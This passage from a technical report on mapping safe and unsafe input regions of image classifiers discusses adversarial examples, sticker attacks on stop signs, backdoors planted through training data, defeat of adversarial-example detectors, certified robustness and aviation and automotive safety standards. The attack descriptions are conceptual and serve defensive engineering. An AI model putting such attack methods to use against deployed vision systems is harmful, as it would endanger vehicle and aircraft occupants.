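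Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that harmful small changes take little computation to find, but that chance seldom produces a harmful change unless it is large. Leaving out the small ones therefore has little effect on an estimate of accidents.

Almost no region would qualify as safe if a safe region could contain no adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks hardened by adversarial training, which includes altered pictures in the training data. On small colour photographs, the best of these networks labels 75.28% correctly under attack. If a region contains 20 such photographs and the results are independent, the chance that the network labels all 20 correctly under attack is about 0.3%.

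Hardening also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. That network labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Even if the ordinary network failed on every attacked picture, the hardened one would make fewer errors overall only if attackers supplied more than about 7% of the pictures. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar figure, 7.1%, for another pair of networks. This comparison counts all errors equally, so the threshold would be lower if errors under attack did more harm.

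Hardening can also make a network less accurate in bad weather. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training reduced accuracy in heavy artificial fog. On pictures with severely altered contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. An engineer who hardened the runway detector would therefore have to test it again in the fog region.

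### The case for including them

A low error rate doesn't protect a system from someone who can search for the errors. In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker tries ordinary, unaltered inputs until the system gets one wrong. Suppose a car's sign recogniser misreads one stop sign in 200 in clear daylight. An attacker who tries 200 signs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the car misreads, and can then exploit that sign repeatedly.

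Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper about how much the volume of errors matters. They argue that, when little is known about the attacker, a classifier that fails on a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, happen reliably and affect many networks. He points to an attack whose altered inputs have zero total volume, so uniform random sampling would practically never draw one, yet most undefended networks fail on them with high probability.

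Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network failed on fewer than one input in 100 million.

An attack can also undermine calculations about the whole system. As calculated in the previous section, missing eleven pictures in a row is extremely unlikely if the misses are independent. But if someone has altered a sign, it stays altered in every picture as the car approaches, so the misses are likely to occur together.

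### Why high purity is not robustness

A region can be almost entirely safe and still have a failure very close to every picture in it. Ford and colleagues show this for random noise. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of a picture's n colour values, which lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be the share of noisy pictures that the network gets wrong, and assume that the failing region has a flat boundary.

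Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Setting this equal to μ gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the failure rate μ is 0.5% and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.58 and the distance to the boundary, d, is 0.26. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise, σ√n, is about 39, or 150 times d. Random noise moves the picture a long way, but almost entirely parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can move it directly towards the boundary.

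The noise typically changes each brightness value by about 25 steps out of 255. If all the values affect the result equally, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing about one value in six by a single step.

Greater purity helps surprisingly little. The last column of the table uses the clean-sample bound from the section on random sampling.

| Failure rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Clean samples needed for 99.9% confidence |
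|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.26 | 1,379 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | about 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | about 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | about 6.9 billion |

Cutting the failure rate from 0.5% to one in a billion takes five million times as many samples but moves the boundary only 2.3 times as far away.

The formula assumes that the boundary is flat and that the noise never changes the true label. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test picture, they compared the noise level that caused 1% errors with the nearest error an attack could find. Most results were close to the formula. In one example with σ = 0.08, the network mistook 0.1% of the noisy pictures for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When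 any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at only 0.024. A hardened digit classifier was an exception, because it resisted small changes better but did no better in noise.

A second result is that at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure, whatever the shape of the failing region. This follows from a theorem about Gaussian distributions, and a flat boundary is the best case for the network. The original picture can be farther from failure than the noisy ones. For example, if the network failed only on pictures more than 39 away from the original, typical noisy pictures would lie just inside that limit, while the original would be 39 away from it.

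The gap between random and deliberate changes is large because the input has many dimensions. With two scene parameters and the same σ, the noise has a typical length of 0.14, which is less than the distance to the boundary. High purity is therefore less misleading for scene parameters in this respect, but they leave out much of what an attacker can change.

### Altered signs in clear daylight

A sign recogniser might have a safe region labelled "clear daylight, under 50 metres". These parameters limit the weather, light and distance, but not what is on the sign. The National Academies report that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. A stop sign with such a sticker, 30 metres away in sunshine, would still be inside the region.

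An engineer who tests the region with 1,379 simulated pictures will normally use unaltered signs, so all the tests can pass without providing any evidence about altered ones. A proof that uses a learned image decoder also fails to cover altered signs if the decoder generates only ordinary ones.

The engineer could add parameters for a sticker's position and size, but its pattern matters too. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values, so describing every possible pattern brings back most of the difficulty of working in pixel space.

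Attackers can also make kinds of changes that an engineer didn't prepare for. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that resisted changes of up to 30% of the brightness range in every pixel. They could make it misread every digit by changing only the background, with no limit on how much they changed it, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

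The attacker may also have supplied the training data and used it to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The trigger might be a small mark that changes the label of any picture it appears on. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the mark, so they don't reveal the backdoor. Wurm proves that, if a widely held assumption of complexity theory is true, deciding whether a network has a trigger with values from a fixed list belongs to a harder class of problems than proving robustness. An engineer therefore can't in general rule out a backdoor with a manageable number of robustness checks.

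### Guarantees that survive an attacker

If a network is proven right on every picture in a set, an attacker can't find a failure there. PREMAP and its extension produce polytopes with this guarantee. A proof that the network is right on at least 90% of a region's volume, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't stop an attacker, who can choose a picture from the rest of the region. A system using the network could still rely on the polytopes if it checked that each live input lay inside one.

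Such proofs can cover every pattern an attacker could put in a small patch, up to 6 by 6 pixels on a 32-by-32 picture in the earlier experiments. But each proof applies to only one patch position on one picture, and a 6-by-6 patch has 729 possible positions.

Purity estimates from sampling, error rates for slices and the bounds in uncertainty wrappers do not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs, because they describe how often a network fails on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Conformal thresholds also fail, because the failures an attacker designs are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

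Most monitors can also be defeated, because an attacker can look for an input that fools both the network and the monitor. Gilmer and colleagues cite work that defeated many detectors of adversarial examples. They point out that detection is much easier if the attacker has to act first, because the defender can then collect examples and train on them. The defender loses this advantage if the map of safe and unsafe regions is fixed before deployment, since the attacker then acts second.

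Random sampling can protect against an attacker if it is part of the classifier. Randomized smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise to the live picture many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. If at most a share μ of the noisy copies would get another label, no change shorter than −σΦ⁻¹(μ) can alter the result. With σ = 0.1, 1,379 unanimous votes therefore protect the label up to a distance of 0.26 with 99.9% confidence. The attacker can't aim at particular samples, because the system draws them after receiving the picture. But at 30 pictures per second, this takes over 41,000 runs of the network every second. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a single run of the network could still be wrong.

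Brau and colleagues favour networks designed to limit how quickly their outputs can change. If the list of scores never changes by more than L times the change in the picture, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. For straight-line distance, the label can't change within

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, this distance is 0.42. The calculation needs only one run of the network, so a system can do it for every picture it receives. If an attacker has altered the picture by less than this distance, the original would have received the same label, though as with any robustness proof, that label may still be wrong.

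### Current certified and measured robustness

Researchers report two kinds of robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label. Measured accuracy is the share that the network still labels correctly under the attacks researchers have tried, so a better attack could lower it. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together found that 18 defences were weaker than first reported.

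In the table, a step is 1/255 of the brightness range. The first four rows all use small colour photographs in ten classes. The last row uses ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

| Kind of accuracy | Permitted change | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Up to 2 steps in every value | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Certified, best in a comparison | Straight-line distance of 0.42 | 49.0% | Hu and colleagues |
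| Measured, best of 98 networks | Up to 8 steps in every value | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| Measured, one smaller network design | Up to 32 steps in every value | 11.5% | *Time-Efficient Evaluation* |
| Measured, average of 30 networks on ImageNet | Up to 4 steps in every value | 46.7% | Bunzel |

The second row comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). A distance of 0.42, spread evenly over a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, changes every value by about 2 steps. The fourth row comes from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), where the same design reached 47% with a limit of 8 steps. With ten classes, 11.5% is hardly better than guessing, and 32 steps is only an eighth of the brightness range. Stickers can change pixels by much more, although they cover only part of the picture.

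Certified networks have become much larger. Since the National Academies wrote in 2025 that certification methods did not scale to large networks, Hu and colleagues have built certified ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion weights. At a distance of 1, these improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance changes each colour value by less than one step. The method requires a specially designed network, so it can't certify an existing detector. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer for changes as large as convolutional networks can withstand.

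### Separate claims for accidents and attacks

An engineer can make separate claims about accidental and deliberate inputs. For the sign recogniser, the claim about accidental inputs could be: "In clear daylight and at under 50 metres, the network misreads at most 0.5% of unaltered stop signs, with 99.9% confidence." Testing 1,379 independent signs without an error would support this claim if the tested signs represent those the car will meet. The claim should state that it excludes signs someone has altered or selected to cause an error.

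The second claim has to specify what the attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and permitted changes, and whether the attacker can choose the original picture. One such claim could be, "For each of these 500 pictures, changing any or all of the values by up to 2 steps each does not alter the label." A network with a known Lipschitz constant could also support a claim about live pictures: "If the calculated distance is at least 0.42, an attacker who altered the picture by less than 0.42 did not change its label."

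Neither version covers a large sticker or a bag over the sign. To cover those cases, the engineer has to make a claim about the whole car, for example that it stops at every junction where its stored map shows a stop sign, whatever the camera detects. Testers would have to check this claim with the sign covered, altered and missing, and consider an attacker who interferes with the map or satellite positioning.

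## Regions in safety standards and safety cases

Claims like these go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety engineers divide up situations in their own ways, and a map of the input space is useful to them only if it fits those divisions.

### Known or unknown, safe or hazardous

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them is broken. For example, a camera network may miss a pedestrian in fog while every chip is working, because the network isn't good enough for those conditions. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, engineers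 have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown hazardous ones.

Mapping methods move scenarios between these groups:

| Before | Method | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, safe | Proof or clean random sample | Known, safe |
| Unknown, hazardous | Simulator search, slice discovery or a verifier's counterexample | Known, hazardous |
| Known, hazardous | Retraining or another sensor | Known, safe, if new tests confirm it |

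Scenarios can also end up in the wrong group when the sample is clean, because a region with 99.5% purity is labeled "safe" even though up to 0.5% of it may be hazardous.

No method can empty the unknown hazardous group, because a map covers only the conditions its axes can express. An engineer can add an axis for standing water on the runway, but not for a condition nobody has thought of. (The unknown safe group never empties either, but that only costs availability.)

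Engineers can still limit how often the aircraft meets such conditions. If 2,995 representative approaches contain no unexplained miss, the clean-sample bound gives 95% confidence that at most one approach in 1,000 has one. The usual target for airliners is far stricter. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives it as at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Showing that by flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

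ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the claim about attackers needs an argument of its own.

### The declared safe region and what to do outside it

The operational design domain is the region that a manufacturer declares safe. The usual definition for road vehicles, which Sahu and Carlan quote, includes limits on environment, geography, time of day and road features. A declared region may still contain unsafe inputs. If the runway detector's domain were "daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km", it would include the strip with the sun in view, where nobody knows the miss rate.

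Aviation engineers also distinguish the domain of the aircraft system from that of the learned component. An aircraft might be fit to land in fog using its instruments, even if its runway detector is suitable only for clear air. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe both domains as central to the European guidance. In the United States, the proposed Stay in Your Lane Act would require manufacturers to publish the domain of each driving automation system and keep the system inside it, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki.

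ISO 21448 lists system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority among its remedies. For the runway detector, these remedies give four possible responses to an unsafe region.

The simplest option is to exclude the region. At the first airport, 10% of approaches are in poor visibility and 5% have the sun in view, so excluding both leaves 85% of approaches. At the foggier airport, excluding both leaves at most half. The computer can calculate the sun angle from the time, position and heading, but it needs a sensor to measure visibility.

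Another response is to add a second sensor that also finds the runway. Suppose it misses 10% of runways in fog, where the camera misses 9.1%. If the two fail independently, both miss on 0.91% of foggy approaches, just within the operator's limit of 1%. But if the new sensor misses 20% of the runways that the camera misses, both miss on 1.8% of approaches. The engineer therefore has to test the two together.

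The engineer could also retrain the network on foggy pictures to shrink the unsafe region, but would then have to test the clear-air region again.

The last response is to hand over to the pilot, which takes time. If the pilot needs 10 seconds to take over and the aircraft flies at 35 m/s, the warning has to come at least 350 m before the point where the pilot must act. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA (2026) wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to recover.

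### What the guidance requires

The most detailed public guidance on safety cases for learned components is probably *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. In the verification stage, engineers must check every safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both. The checks must be sufficiently independent of the development team, which must not see the verification data.

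Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepSafe, which verifies balls around clusters of labelled inputs, as an example of evidence from formal verification. They describe regions of an unmanned aircraft's inputs in which a network always advises "weak left". AMLAS also requires engineers to justify that the proven property represents the safety requirement. Since DeepSafe checks only the network's outputs, engineers have to argue separately that "weak left" is the right advice throughout the region. Hawkins and colleagues also caution that proving a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 around one image reveals little about how it performs in rain.

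For cars, Gauerhof (2024) notes in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, explicitly explains how to make learned functions safe. ISO was still preparing a specification on AI in road vehicles when she wrote, and published it in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800.

EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring a map of the input space. Its March 2024 concept paper expects "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set". Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, point out that the concept paper doesn't settle how to demonstrate this coverage. They propose dividing each parameter into bins, removing combinations that are impossible or harmless, and listing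 the remaining combinations that no test has reached. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the second step removed about 60% of the combinations.

A combination counts as covered once a single test falls inside it, whatever the result. Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Even if the test was drawn at random and passed, it would show with 95% confidence only that the property holds for at least 5% of the inputs in that combination. A fully covered domain can therefore still be almost entirely undecided on a map of safe and unsafe regions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that the literature still has no complete process for meeting EASA's requirements for representative and complete data.

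The European rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a third edition of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

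The industry standard for learned components in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. Its committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due on 31 December. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes information security and anything above assurance level C, on a scale whose top level, A, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. A runway detector might therefore qualify if it advises a pilot, but probably not if it lands the aircraft unaided.

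### A safety argument for the runway detector

Suppose the operator wants to claim that the detector misses the runway on at most 1% of the approaches for which the system accepts its output, and that this is safe enough. The domain is visibility of at least 4 km with the sun at least 10° from the camera's line of sight. A short argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A miss on 1% of approaches is tolerable | Analysis and simulation of the whole aircraft after a miss |
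| Inside the domain, the detector misses on at most 0.9% of approaches | About 1,020 fresh approaches with at most one miss, for 99.9% confidence |
| **Weakest step:** the test approaches represent those the aircraft will fly | Weather records, coverage of combined conditions, flights at several airports |
| The monitor rejects all approaches with the sun in view and at least 90% of those in poor visibility | Tests of the sun calculation and of a separate visibility sensor |
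| After a rejection, the pilot can land without the detector or break off the approach | Trials with pilots |
| The installed network is the one that was tested | Version records |

The limit inside the domain is 0.9% because the monitor isn't perfect. It lets through one in ten poor-visibility approaches, which is 1% of all approaches at the first airport, and the detector misses the runway on 9.1% of those. If the test had established a limit of only 1% in clear air, the limit for all accepted approaches would be about 1.1%. At the foggier airport, if the other half of the approaches are all in clear air, the limit inside the domain would have to be about 0.2%, so the operator can't reuse the argument there unchanged.

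The claim about representative tests is the weakest because the engineer can't establish it by counting. Willers and colleagues explain that people can judge a data set only by features they can name, such as weather or daylight, and may overlook others that matter to the network, such as slight differences in camera position between vehicles. Suppose 5% of approaches inside the domain are to wet runways, the detector misses 30% of those, and none of the test flights had a wet runway. The true miss rate inside the domain is then about 1.6%, but the test could still pass. The evidence for the monitor has the same weakness, since the visibility sensor's tests may lack some kinds of fog.

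If the engineer replaced the test flights with a proof that used a learned image decoder and a verifier, the weak step in the argument would become the claim that the decoder's images represent what the camera records.

### Why retraining makes a map out of date

Training changes the weights throughout a network, so a network retrained on fog may also behave differently in clear air. Suppose retraining cuts the miss rate in poor visibility from 9.1% to 3% but raises it in clear air from 0.1% to 0.6%. With 90% of approaches in clear air, the overall miss rate falls from 1% to 0.84%. But a system that uses the detector only in clear air would miss six times as often with the new network.

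Some of the evidence survives:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proven regions and activation rules | Prove again, since the proofs apply to the old weights |
| Sampled regions, simulated boundaries and error rates for slices | Test the new network again |
| Monitors that use activations or past failures | Rebuild and set new thresholds |
| Weather records, sun calculation and visibility sensor | Keep |
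| Analysis of which errors the aircraft tolerates | Keep, if the rest of the system is unchanged |

The engineer can run the new network on recorded approaches instead of flying them all again. But if the detector steers the aircraft, a recording can't show where a different output would have taken it. And if the developers chose the new training data by looking at failures in those recordings, the result will be too favourable. Willers and colleagues warn that using a test set repeatedly amounts to optimising for it, even if nobody trains on it directly. A new version must therefore be tested on some recordings that the developers have never seen.

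A map can also go out of date while the network stays the same. A new camera, a different mounting angle or a new type of runway lighting changes the inputs, so the old error rates may no longer apply. EASA asks applicants how they will detect falling performance and changes in the data after the system enters service.

### Published examples

Public safety cases that divide a perception model's input space in this way are hard to find. Gauerhof's thesis includes a first draft of a safety case for a pedestrian detector, as a research example. As described earlier, Xwing used the results of a simulator search to support its case for certifying a cargo aircraft, but the certification is not complete.

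The closest example may be the "safety net" for collision-avoidance networks like ACAS Xu. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, verifiers checked whether the network's advice always matched the original lookup table. If they couldn't confirm a match, the system stored the table's entries for that box. In flight, it would look for a stored entry first and use the network only if there was none. Later work based a certification argument for this design on the draft aviation standard.

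Christensen and colleagues' own version checks every point on a grid instead of proving whole boxes. Their best networks match at least 97% of the original table, and a small second table corrects the rest. The combined system is nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The checks guarantee correct advice only at the grid points, while the box proofs also cover the inputs between those points.

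The design depends on a table that holds the right answer for every grid point, so the system can use the table wherever the network is wrong. A runway detector has no such table, so in its unsafe and undecided regions the system has to rely on another sensor or the pilot, or break off the approach.
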